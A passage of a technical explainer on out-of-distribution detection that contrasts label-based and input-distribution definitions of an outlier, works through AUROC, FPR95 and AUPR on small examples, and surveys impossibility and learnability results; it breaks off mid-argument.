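# Discriminative and generative out-of-distribution detection: two definitions of an outlier and how they change evaluation

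## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the machine learning task of recognising inputs unlike the data a system was trained on. An image classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane "cat" or "dog", often with nothing in the output to suggest a problem. An OOD detector adds a check that flags the airplane, so the larger system can withhold the answer or pass the image to a person. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). Inputs the detector should flag are called outliers, though researchers disagree about which inputs those are.

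The term dates from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which also proposed the field's first standard tests. Hendrycks and Gimpel started from the problem that classifiers fail without warning. A typical classifier computes one number per class, then applies softmax, which exponentiates the numbers and divides each result by their sum so that the outputs look like probabilities. Because exponentials grow fast, a small lead for one class turns into a large probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top-scoring digit an average probability of 91%. The cat-and-dog example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the airplane may get a confident label if it happens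 to have the features that separate cats from dogs.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that outliers tend to get lower top probabilities than ID inputs, even when both are high. A detector can use that gap even if the probabilities themselves, such as the 91%, are inaccurate.

### Score and threshold

Most detectors have two parts: a function s(x) that gives each input x a single number, and a threshold λ. If a higher score means "more in-distribution", the detector accepts x when s(x) is above λ and flags it otherwise. Some papers reverse the scale. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines the score as "OOD-ness" and flags any input whose score reaches the threshold. Multiplying every score by −1 converts one form into the other.

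Hendrycks and Gimpel used the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely class. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs gives a cat photograph 0.98 for cat and 0.02 for dog, and gives an airplane photograph 0.36 for cat and 0.64 for dog. A threshold of 0.9 accepts the cat, which scores 0.98, and flags the airplane, which scores 0.64. It would also flag a blurred dog that scored 0.7 and accept a different airplane that scored 0.95. A threshold high enough to flag the second airplane would also reject more cats and dogs.

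The score ranks inputs, and the threshold determines which ones are flagged as outliers. Research concentrates on the score because the right threshold depends on how harmful missed outliers and false alarms are in a given application. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs pass, as Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) did in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*.

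Two main kinds of model can produce the score. A classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x. For the airplane, p(cat|x) and p(dog|x) must add up to 1, however little the picture resembles either animal. A generative model learns p(x), the probability of the input itself (for images, strictly a probability density), and needs no labels. p(x) totals 1 over all possible images, so a model of cat and dog photographs can in principle give an airplane a very low probability. For text, the generative model is a language model. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) scores a passage by the typical probability of each token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. Scoring per token keeps long passages from seeming improbable just because of their length.

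The joint distribution factors as p(x,y) = p(y|x)p(x), and neither factor determines the other. For example, a rare input can have an obvious label. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the 2016 baseline with showing that a model of p(y|x) can detect unfamiliar inputs, so a model of p(x) is not strictly necessary.

### Semantic and covariate shift

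An input can differ from the training data through semantic shift or covariate shift. Semantic shift introduces classes absent from training, like the airplane. Covariate shift changes how inputs look or read but not their classes, as when a classifier trained on photographs is given a cartoon of a cat. In the notation of *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that set out much of the field's vocabulary, covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), but not the distribution of labels, P(Y). Semantic shift changes P(Y), and it also changes P(X) because inputs from new classes look different, as airplanes do from cats.

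Semantic shift also varies in degree. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues count pictures of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as "near" outliers. They count handwritten digits as "far" outliers, which are easier to detect.

Work on text often uses the name background shift for a change of the covariate kind. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* gives the example of a sentiment classifier that moves from film reviews to book reviews: "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise, but "movie" gives way to "book". The same work shows why the choice of model matters here. It splits an input into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which do not, and it assumes that the two are independent. By Bayes' rule,

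p(y|x) ∝ p · p(semantic|y) · p(y).

The first factor is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. A pure background shift therefore does not change an ideal classifier's output. The factor remains in p(x), so a generative model can detect background shifts, including irrelevant ones. Real features rarely separate this cleanly, and trained classifiers are not ideal, so the derivation only suggests a tendency to look for in experiments.

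### Measuring a detector

Researchers test a detector on a mix of ID inputs held back from training and inputs they have labelled as outliers. They compute a score for each input and measure how well the scores separate the two groups. Accuracy is a poor summary because, if outliers are rare, a detector that never flags anything will be right nearly all the time.

The main metric is usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. With ID inputs as the positive class, the curve plots the share of ID inputs the detector accepts (the true positive rate) against the share of outliers it accepts (the false positive rate) at every threshold. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a random ID input as more in-distribution than a random outlier, so AUROC is easy to compute by hand on a small test set.

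Suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two outliers score 0.7 and 0.3. There are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of an ID input with an outlier. The ID inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both outliers, and the one at 0.6 scores higher than only the outlier at 0.3. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. Papers often report AUROC as a percentage. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested a rough scale, which they called debatable, where 90 to 100 is excellent and 50 to 60 is a fail.

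AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, uses a single threshold. Liang and colleagues define it as the share of outliers accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. In the small test, accepting 95% of three ID inputs means accepting all three, so the threshold has to be just below 0.6. It then accepts the outlier at 0.7 and rejects the one at 0.3, which makes FPR95 50%.

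AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how reliable the detector's positive predictions are. Precision is the share of inputs marked positive that are positive, and recall is the true positive rate. One standard way to estimate the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each true positive. If ID inputs are positive and the ranking is ID, ID, outlier, ID, outlier, the precisions at the three ID inputs are 1, 1 and 3/4, which average 0.92.

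All of this took ID inputs as the positive class, and much of the literature does the reverse. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat outliers as positive, on the view that the anomaly is the thing to be found. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The small test gives different answers under the two conventions:

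| Measure | ID inputs positive | Outliers positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| FPR95 | 50% (one outlier of two accepted) | 33% (one ID input of three flagged) |
| AUPR | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| AUPR of random scores | 0.60 | 0.40 |

AUROC stays the same when the positive class is swapped, because reversing both the labels and the scores leaves every pair in the same order. FPR95 does not, so published figures can look comparable when they measure different errors. For the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.7% against one set of outliers, and Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.9% averaged over several. The first figure is the percentage of outliers that the detector missed, and the second is the percentage of genuine CIFAR-10 images that it wrongly flagged.

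Papers differ on whether in-distribution (ID) inputs or outliers are the positive class. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (May 2026) treats ID inputs as positive. *What Information Matters?* (May 2026), on outliers in graph data, treats outliers as positive and defines FPR95 as the rate at which ID samples are misclassified. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats ID inputs as positive for AUROC and outliers as positive for AUPR. Anyone comparing FPR95 or AUPR across papers has to check each paper's definition first.

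AUPR also depends on the ratio of ID inputs to outliers in the test. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) state in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that random scores give an AUPR equal to the share of positives in the data, whereas their AUROC is 0.5 whatever the mix. If each ID input in the small test is replaced by ten copies, the same detector's AUROC stays at 0.83, with 50 of 60 pairs in the right order. Its AUPR with outliers as positive falls from 0.83 to 0.58, because the second outlier now ranks behind ten false alarms.

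Hendrycks and Gimpel's results show how much the share of outliers in a test set can affect AUPR. Their detector reached an AUROC of 95% both in separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes and in separating film reviews from product reviews. With outliers as positive, AUPR was 97% on the images, where outliers made up about 67% of the test set, but only 60% on the reviews, where they made up 11%. With ID inputs as positive, it was 89% on the images and 99% on the reviews. An AUPR is nearly impossible to interpret without its baseline. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used one outlier for every five ID inputs throughout, so random scores would give an AUPR of about 17%.

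The usual argument for reporting AUPR is that it works better when one class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier compare two tests in which a classifier finds 60% of the positives and wrongly marks 40% of the negatives. With ten positives and ten negatives, 60% of its positive verdicts are correct, but with five positives and fifteen negatives, only 33% are. This difference matters to anyone who must follow up each alarm, and the ROC curve does not show it.

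In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) accept the arithmetic but reject the general conclusion that AUPR is better for comparing models on imbalanced data. They prove that AUROC is 1 minus the average false positive rate when each positive's score is used as a threshold. AUPR is also 1 minus an average of these rates, but each rate is first divided by the share of all inputs that score above the threshold, and the average is multiplied by the share of negatives. Few inputs score above a high threshold, so AUPR gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. Swapping a negative with the positive ranked just below it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPR more when the pair ranks higher.

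The choice of metric should therefore depend on which errors matter. With outliers as the positive class, AUPR suits a reviewer who has time to check only the few most suspicious inputs. It suits a safety check less well, because the serious error there is an outlier ranked too low for anyone to look at. *What Information Matters?* recommends AUPR solely because of class imbalance, which McDermott and colleagues' result does not support.

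### Neighbouring fields

Several older fields work on nearly the same problem, and Yang and colleagues sort them by what they detect and what else they require. Anomaly detection doesn't distinguish between classes within the normal data, and looks for either covariate shift (such as a scratch on a factory part) or semantic shift. Novelty detection is close to semantic anomaly detection, but aims more to learn from new cases than to reject them. Open-set recognition asks a classifier to reject unknown classes and label the known ones correctly. OOD detection usually has the same aim and differs mainly in how it is tested. Open-set work splits the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD work usually takes outliers from another dataset.

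Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) revised this taxonomy in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, after models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with text, had appeared. They found that open-set recognition had merged into OOD detection and that there was little active research on novelty detection, which left OOD detection and the covariate kind of anomaly detection as the active areas. CLIP also makes an unfamiliar input harder to define, since its training data probably included airplanes and nearly everything else. Researchers who use CLIP count an image as an outlier when it fits none of the class names the user supplied.

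## Two definitions of an outlier

Suppose someone gives the cat-and-dog classifier a pencil sketch of a cat. The sketch belongs to a training class, but it looks very different from the training photographs. Some researchers define an outlier by its class, so the detector should accept the sketch. Others define an outlier by the distribution it came from, so the detector should flag the sketch even if the classifier correctly labels it a cat.

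### The formal statements

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Optimization*, put the two definitions next to each other. Their training data are pairs (x, y), where y is one of C training classes. Each outlier a also has a label, from a second set of classes. The label-disjoint definition requires that the two sets have no element in common:

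Y_in = {1, …, C}, Y_out = {C+1, …, C+C′}, Y_in ∩ Y_out = ∅.

For the cat-and-dog classifier, Y_in is {cat, dog} and Y_out might be {airplane, horse, teapot}. The names in Y_out only determine which inputs are outliers, and the detector never needs them.

The input-distribution definition leaves labels out. Training inputs come from a distribution p(x), outliers come from a distribution p(a), and the only requirement is that

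p(a) ≠ p(x).

Lin and colleagues attribute the first definition to discriminative models and the second to generative models. For the first, they cite four methods that start from a classifier: outlier exposure, by Hendrycks and colleagues, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about example outliers; ODIN, a detector by Liang and colleagues; the energy score from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), by Liu, Owens and colleagues; and a 2018 method by Lee and colleagues that measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class centre. For the second, they cite three 2020 papers on detecting outliers with deep generative models, by Wang, Serrà and Xiao, each with colleagues. Lin and colleagues' own training method, HOOD, follows the label-disjoint definition.

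These statements are short, and they leave out what a detector meets in use. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a fuller version of the label-disjoint definition. They start with a joint distribution over ID inputs and their labels, and a second joint distribution over outliers, whose labels all fall outside the training set. Test data come from a mixture of the two:

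D_XY = (1 − π) · D_in + π · D_out.

Here π is the share of outliers, which is unknown in advance and can be anything from 0 up to but not including 1. The detector receives only x, not its label. It has to assign x to the right class if x came from D_in and flag x if it came from D_out. It does not have to distinguish between kinds of outlier, so Fang and colleagues put all outliers into one extra class, K+1, where K is the number of training classes. For example, if cats are a training class but teapots and airplanes are not, classifying a teapot as a cat is an error, but confusing it with an airplane is not, because both belong to class K+1.

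The input-distribution definition has a fuller version too. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, write it as a statistical test on a single input:

H₀: x ~ P
H_A: x ~ Q, for some Q in 𝒬, where 𝒬 does not contain P.

P is the training distribution, and 𝒬 is the family of other distributions that x might have come from. The detector's score, such as the log-probability of x under P, is the test statistic, and flagging x means rejecting H₀. Most tests of this type use many samples, but an OOD detector has to test each input on its own because the result determines whether the larger system passes that input to the classifier.

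If 𝒬 contains every distribution other than P, no detector can beat chance against all of them, for reasons the next section explains. Researchers therefore have to choose which distributions 𝒬 includes. One option is the set of distributions that produce only new classes. With that choice, the test effectively becomes the label-disjoint definition, provided that new classes change the distribution of inputs.

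Under the label-disjoint definition, an image's true class determines whether it is an outlier, while under the input-distribution definition, its source does. If two sources can produce exactly the same image, the input-distribution definition makes it an outlier when it comes from one and not when it comes from the other.

### How the definitions relate

We first assume that every possible image x has exactly one correct class g(x). For all ID images, g(x) is cat or dog, and for all label-disjoint outliers, it is something else. Because Y_in and Y_out share no classes, no image can come from both distributions. Their supports, the sets of inputs they can produce, are therefore disjoint. Distributions with disjoint supports cannot be equal, so every label-disjoint source of outliers also satisfies p(a) ≠ p(x).

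The converse is false, and the proof fails if the image does not determine the class. Four sources of test images for the cat-and-dog classifier show how the definitions come apart:

| Source of test images | Only new classes? | Different input distribution? | Can it produce an image that training could also have produced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of airplanes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sketches of cats | No | Yes | No |
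| Cat and dog photographs, 90% cats instead of 50% | No | Yes | Yes, always |
| Photographs of wolves | Yes | Yes | Yes, sometimes |

Airplanes are outliers under both definitions. Many standard tests resemble this case, such as those in which a model trained on CIFAR-10 has to detect photographs of house numbers. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath find it reasonable to assume that these two distributions have disjoint supports, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples. They add that the assumption is untestable.

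Sketches of cats are outliers only under the input-distribution definition. The sketches and the training photographs have disjoint supports even though both show cats, so disjoint supports do not imply new classes. A perfect model of the training photographs would assign every sketch zero probability, while a perfect classifier would label every sketch a cat.

The change in the share of cats is a stranger case. If p_cat and p_dog are the distributions of cat and dog photographs, the training distribution is 0.5·p_cat + 0.5·p_dog and the new one is 0.9·p_cat + 0.1·p_dog. These distributions differ, so the input-distribution definition, taken literally, makes every image from the new source an outlier, even though each is an ordinary photograph of a cat or a dog.

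A detector can still do better than chance here, but only by flagging normal cats, which nobody would want. A cat photograph is 1.8 times as probable under the new source as under the old one, and a dog photograph is one fifth as probable, so the best detector for this shift would score every dog as more in-distribution than every cat. A random ID input is a dog while a random outlier is a cat with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The two are the same animal with probability 0.5, and such ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. The shift is a property of the collection rather than of any image in it, so it is easy to detect in a batch. Among 100 images, the old source would give about 50 cats and the new one about 90.

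For the other definition, Yang and colleagues say that outliers should have no labels in common with the training data, but their formula, P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), only requires the label distributions to differ between the training data (P) and the test data (P′). A change from 50% to 90% cats satisfies the formula even though both datasets have the same labels. Lin and colleagues' condition that the label sets don't overlap, Y_in ∩ Y_out = ∅, expresses the intended meaning better.

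Wolves are outliers under the label-disjoint definition because "wolf" is not a training class. But some dogs look so much like wolves that a photograph may not be enough to tell them apart. For those photographs there is no function g(x), so the proof above does not apply, and the supports can overlap even though the label sets do not. Fang and colleagues' framework allows for this because it uses joint distributions, in which the same x can occur with a training label in one component and an outside label in the other. They analyse the overlapping and non-overlapping cases separately.

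A new class might not change the input distribution at all. For example, a system trained on photographs of one identical twin might receive photographs of the other. The label is new, but p(a) could equal p(x), and then no detector that sees only the photograph could beat chance. A source that shares no labels with the training data can therefore fail to be an outlier source under the input-distribution definition, though an exact match like this must be very rare.

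Class names can also be ambiguous. CIFAR-10 includes the classes "truck" and "automobile", and CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes, includes "pickup truck". Hendrycks and colleagues describe the classes of the two datasets as disjoint but similar. A pickup truck is an outlier for a CIFAR-10 classifier if we compare only the class names, even though it is a truck in ordinary English and labeling it "truck" is correct. The label-disjoint definition is only as precise as the class descriptions, which in most datasets are one or two words long.

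### How the wording changed

Hendrycks and Gimpel originally defined the task as predicting whether a test example is "from a different distribution from the training data". This definition does not mention classes, and their experiments covered both kinds of outlier. In one, they trained a classifier on 15 newsgroup topics and used 5 other topics as outliers, which meets the label-disjoint definition. In another, they trained a speech recogniser on clean recordings, and the outliers were the same kind of recordings with background noise added from places such as airports and restaurants. The speech was still clearly audible and its content had not changed, so these recordings were outliers only under the input-distribution definition. The softmax detector had an AUROC of 75% on the new topics and 98% to 100% on the noisy speech.

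Later papers on classifiers kept the general wording. Liang and colleagues define two distributions over images, P_X and Q_X, and a hidden variable Z that indicates which one an image came from. The detector has to recover Z. This setup is close to Fang and colleagues' mixture with the labels removed. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a sample comes from the learned distribution D_in, and call everything else out-of-distribution. Liu and colleagues describe an out-of-distribution input as one that the model should not classify because it differs from the training data.

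Lin and colleagues list all three papers as discriminative, but none of the three defines its problem in terms of disjoint labels. The label "discriminative" fits their test data better than it fits their definitions. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested their CIFAR-10 classifier on textures, house numbers and scenes, which are not CIFAR-10 classes.

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) first describe outliers in general as samples from any distribution other than the training one, then explicitly narrow the definition for their paper to inputs whose class y is not in the training set. They chose the narrower definition because they wanted to identify bacteria from DNA sequences, where the serious error is to give a new bacterium the name of a known one. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that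 are still unknown.

In 2021, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reported "little consensus on the formal definition" of an outlier. In a survey the same year, Yang and colleagues proposed that "distribution" should mean the distribution of labels for most machine learning tasks. They argued that people expect a good classifier to cope with changes in appearance. A detector that rejects every sketch of a cat works against researchers trying to make classifiers recognise sketches.

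Yang and colleagues also give a more general rule: a detector should flag inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For an ordinary image classifier, those are inputs from new classes. A program that has learned to play one game should not act in any other environment, and a hospital may want a model to read only scans exactly like those it was trained on. In cases like the last two, Yang and colleagues accept the input-distribution definition, P(X) ≠ P′(X).

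Hendrycks and Gimpel had argued for a broader use of that definition. They trained a second speech system whose error rate rose only from 29.7% to 30.4% when they added noise, but they still thought it could be important to know that the recordings had changed. Yang and colleagues' rule would lead to a different conclusion for most applications, because this system did generalize to the noise.

However, it is hard to know in advance how well a model generalizes. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* measured the accuracy of text classifiers on data from unfamiliar sources with familiar labels. A classifier trained to tell praise from criticism in film reviews was 93.8% accurate on film reviews and 94.4% on business reviews. The accuracy of a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1% to 77.9% when the sentences came from other genres. In both cases,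 the new texts are outliers under the input-distribution definition but not under the label-disjoint one. Neither definition can replace measuring where the classifier fails, because a detector based on the first would reject reviews that the classifier handles well, and one based on the second would accept sentence pairs on which the classifier's error rate more than doubles.

### Definitions and model families

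"Discriminative" and "generative" are confusing names for the two definitions because they also refer to two families of models, those that learn p(y|x) and those that learn p(x). Lin and colleagues use the words in both senses at once, which makes a paper's type of model seem to determine its definition of an outlier.

Classifiers are associated with defining outliers by class, and models of p(x) with defining them by input, partly because of the data each needs. Training a classifier requires a list of classes, so an obvious way to define an outlier is as an input that belongs to none of them. Someone with only unlabelled data can train a model of p(x), but can describe outliers only by their inputs. Models of p(x) also tend to react more to background shift than classifiers do. The user still decides which outliers the detector should find, and can then choose either kind of model.

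Ren and colleagues' detector uses generative models of DNA sequences, but their outliers are new classes of bacteria. They held back the classes discovered after 2016 for the final test and compared their detector with nine others, eight of them based on classifiers. Hendrycks and Gimpel did the opposite in their noisy speech experiment, testing a classifier-based detector on outliers that differ only in their input distribution. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* tested both families of detector on both kinds of shift. Outlier exposure also works with either family. Hendrycks and colleagues apply it to classifiers and to density models, dropping the label from the training objective when there is none.

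The two families overlap. Liu and colleagues compute their energy score from the outputs of an ordinary classifier, but they justify it as a stand-in for p(x), with high energy meaning low probability. In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, Burapacheep and Li (2024) agree that detection should ideally use p(x), but argue that many classifier-based scores are heuristics that can't be rigorously interpreted as likelihoods. They instead constrain the classifier's features to lie on a sphere and use a known family of distributions on it to compute the likelihood.

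Ordinary classifier training does not by itself determine the energy of an input. Adding the same number c(x) to all of a classifier's raw outputs for an input x changes the energy by −c(x) but leaves the softmax probabilities, and so the usual training loss, unchanged. Any match between energy and p(x) must therefore come from something else, such as the network's structure or an extra term in the loss.

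Separating the definition of an outlier from the model used to detect it also makes criticism of detectors easier to understand. Li and colleagues argue that classifier-based detectors answer the wrong question, because an uncertain prediction, or features far from those of the training data, is not the same as being out-of-distribution. Their objection is to these detectors, not to the label-disjoint definition. If a classifier confidently labels an airplane "dog", the detector has missed an outlier under both definitions. Li and colleagues also find that generative models have fundamental limitations, so they don't think switching to those models solves the problem.

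Some recent work combines the two definitions. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) looks for unfamiliar objects one pixel at a time. Its test, much like that of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, flags a pixel when the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) is high for the pixel's features. But it describes p_out as covering every semantic class outside the training data, which is the label-disjoint definition. Nobody has samples of every such class, so the method estimates the ratio using a stand-in set of example outliers.

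## What can be guaranteed under each definition

No detector can reliably detect every kind of outlier that the input-distribution definition allows in its widest form. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that for any detector, even one whose score uses the exact training distribution p(x), there is a different distribution on which it does no better than chance.

### Every score has a blind spot

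A score reduces an input to one number, so different inputs can have the same score. Drawing an input x from p is therefore equivalent to drawing a score s and then drawing one of the inputs that have that score:

p(x) = p(s) · p(x|s).

Zhang and colleagues keep p(s) and change p(x|s) to construct a distribution q on which the score fails. Outliers from q then have the same distribution of scores as ID inputs, so the detector flags equal shares of both at every threshold and its AUROC is 0.5. The construction works as long as some ID inputs share a score, so that p(x|s) can be changed.

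A world with only five possible images shows what happens to the most obvious score, p(x) itself:

| Image | Training distribution p | Outlier distribution q | p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | infinite |
| D | 0.15 | 0 | infinite |
| E | 0.15 | 0 | infinite |

Images B to E are equally likely in training, and q moves all of their probability onto B. The score p(x) is 0.40 for 40% of ID inputs and 0.15 for the other 60%, and the same is true of the outliers. A threshold between the two values therefore flags 60% of each group. No other score computed from p(x) alone can separate the groups either, because it also gives B, C, D and E the same value.

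Zhang and colleagues give a continuous example in which p is a two-dimensional bell curve whose density depends only on distance from the centre. Their outlier source moves each sample from p onto a diagonal line, keeping its distance from the centre the same. A plot of a few hundred outliers would show the line, but each outlier's density under p is typical of samples from p.

This construction doesn't work for a score that gives every input a different value, but such a score has the same problem. If the outlier source produces only the image with the highest score, no ID input can score above it, so the AUROC is at most 0.5.

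The argument chooses q after fixing the score, and no single q defeats every score. In the five-image world, a detector that ranks B lowest does well against q but fails against a different outlier distribution. Every image that q produces could also have appeared in training, so if all five show cats or dogs, q does not produce outliers under the label-disjoint definition. The theorem is mainly a reason not to take the input-distribution definition literally. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing scores is useful only once researchers have specified which outlier distributions count.

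### The best score for known outliers

If the outlier distribution q is known, the best score is the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x), by the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933). Flagging an input x adds p(x) to the false alarm rate and q(x) to the rate of outliers caught. With a fixed limit on the false alarm rate, a detector therefore catches the most outliers by flagging the inputs with the lowest p(x)/q(x) first and continuing until it reaches the limit.

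*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) adds that this score gives the highest possible AUROC, since it catches the most outliers at every false alarm rate. A Bayesian calculation leads to the same score. If a share π of test inputs are outliers, the odds that x is one of them are

π/(1 − π) · q(x)/p(x).

The first factor is the same for every input, so it affects the threshold but not the ranking.

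In the five-image world, p/q ranks C, D and E highest, then A, then B. Its AUROC against q is 0.815, compared with 0.5 for p alone.

The likelihood ratio is the best score under both definitions. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that it is optimal whether the outliers come from a new class, a corruption of the data or a new domain. The definition only determines which outlier distribution q the detector should be designed for. They also note that the ratio does not depend on the classifier's task, so the best outlier detector may be poor at predicting where the classifier makes mistakes. When they ranked fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty, the ranking for OOD detection was mostly different from the ranking for identifying avoidable error.

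The outlier distribution q is usually unknown, but a detector that leaves it out still makes an assumption about it. According to *FLatS* (2023), most detectors that measure an input's distance from the training data in effect estimate p(x) alone, which amounts to assuming that q is uniform. One can also collect example outliers and train a classifier to tell them from ID inputs. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that an ideal classifier of this kind ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood ratio does. But the q in that ratio is the distribution of the example outliers, so the ranking may not be the best one for other outliers.

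### When the supports overlap

In the five-image world, even the best score reaches an AUROC of only 0.815 because images A and B can come from either source. Zhang and colleagues prove that whenever an outlier source has any chance of producing an input in the support of p, every detector makes errors with positive probability. Better models and more data cannot remove these errors. For the same reason, no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.70 on the earlier change from 50% to 90% cats.

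Overlap also allows a wrong model of the training data to score higher than the true one. Suppose a model of the five images assigns 0.20 to A, 0.05 to B and 0.25 to each of the others. The model is wrong because A is the most common image in the training distribution. But it ranks the images in the same order as p/q, so its AUROC against q is 0.815, while the true p scores 0.5. The advantage applies only to this q. If the outlier source moved the probability onto C instead of B, the wrong model's AUROC would drop to 0.395, worse than chance, and the true p would still score 0.5.

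Zhang and colleagues produced the effect with real image models. They needed a training distribution whose density they knew, so they used GLOW, a generative model that computes the density of an image, and treated a version trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution. They then trained a smaller GLOW model on 40,000 images sampled from the first and stopped training early. The outliers were photographs of celebrities. The smaller model fitted new samples from the true distribution less well than the first model did, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, yet its AUROC was higher, at 0.98 against 0.96. It underestimated the density of both kinds of image, but more so for the celebrities. The experiment covered one pair of datasets and the gap was 0.02, so it shows that the effect can happen but not that it is common.

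None of this applies when the supports are disjoint. The true p is positive on ID inputs and zero on every outlier, so it separates them perfectly, and any failure of a density-based detector must come from errors in its estimate of p. Zhang and colleagues believe such errors explain the known failures on standard image tests. Some researchers instead blame the use of likelihood itself and prefer to test whether an input lies in the typical set, the region that holds nearly all the probability.

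### Learning without seeing outliers

Real detectors have to learn about p from a finite sample. Fang and colleagues study what detectors can learn under the label-disjoint definition. In their theory, a "domain" is a pair of distributions, one ID and one outlier. The learner gets n labelled ID examples and no outliers, then picks a rule from a fixed set, such as all the rules that one neural network can express with different weights.

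OOD detection is learnable for a family of domains if some algorithm's expected error is within ε(n) of the error of the best rule in a given set, where ε(n) falls to zero as the number of training examples, n, grows. The same ε(n) must hold for every domain in the family. This definition adapts PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a standard notion. In ordinary supervised learning, the family can include every possible distribution, but Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible in OOD detection unless the set of rules is trivial.

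Overlap is one cause of failure. In an extreme case, the training photographs show one identical twin and the outliers show the other. If 10% of test photographs show the second twin, the best rule is to accept everything, which gives an error of 10%. If 90% do, the best rule is to flag everything, which gives the same error. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so a learner cannot determine from them which rule to use, and the wrong one gives an error of 90%.

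Zhang and colleagues prove that no detector is perfect when the supports of the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data overlap. Fang and colleagues' result goes further, because in their setting a learner may not even approach the best imperfect detector, however much training data it has.

AUROC does not depend on the share of outliers, but the problem remains. Suppose that images B and C in the five-image world could each show either a dog or a wolf. In one domain the outlier source always produces B, and in another it always produces C. Ranking B last gives an AUROC of 0.925 in the first domain, and ranking C last gives 0.925 in the second. No single ranking achieves 0.925 in both, and a tie between B and C at the bottom gives 0.85 in each. The training data are identical in the two domains, so they cannot be used to choose between the rankings.

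Fang and colleagues show that for a detector with a single training class, built on a fully connected network or one of the common classifier scores, learning is impossible under the error measure if the family contains even one overlapping domain. They conjecture that learning may be possible in some special cases with several training classes, if those classes also overlap with each other. Knowing the share of outliers in advance can also help. In the twin example, a learner given this share would choose the right rule immediately.

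### Disjoint supports are not enough

Removing overlap removes these examples, but learning can still fail. Fang and colleagues prove this using the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of rules is by the largest number of points the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. A finite VC dimension guarantees that supervised learning is possible. In OOD detection with disjoint supports, however, no algorithm can learn the whole family if the VC dimension is finite, the rules can accept infinitely many inputs, and each input is flagged by at least one rule. Neural networks with the usual activation functions have a finite VC dimension.

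One might hope that a more flexible set of rules would solve this. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that it does not, by proving a similar failure for learners that can use any rule at all. Suppose the training inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. No finite sample can exclude a tiny gap somewhere in that range, and all the outliers might be at a single point y inside the gap. If a share π of test inputs are outliers, accepting y when it is the outlier costs an error of π. A learner that wants to keep its error below λ in every such case can therefore accept each y with a probability of at most λ/π. If there is in fact no gap, this caution makes it reject at least 1 − λ/π of the genuine inputs. That error must also stay within λ:

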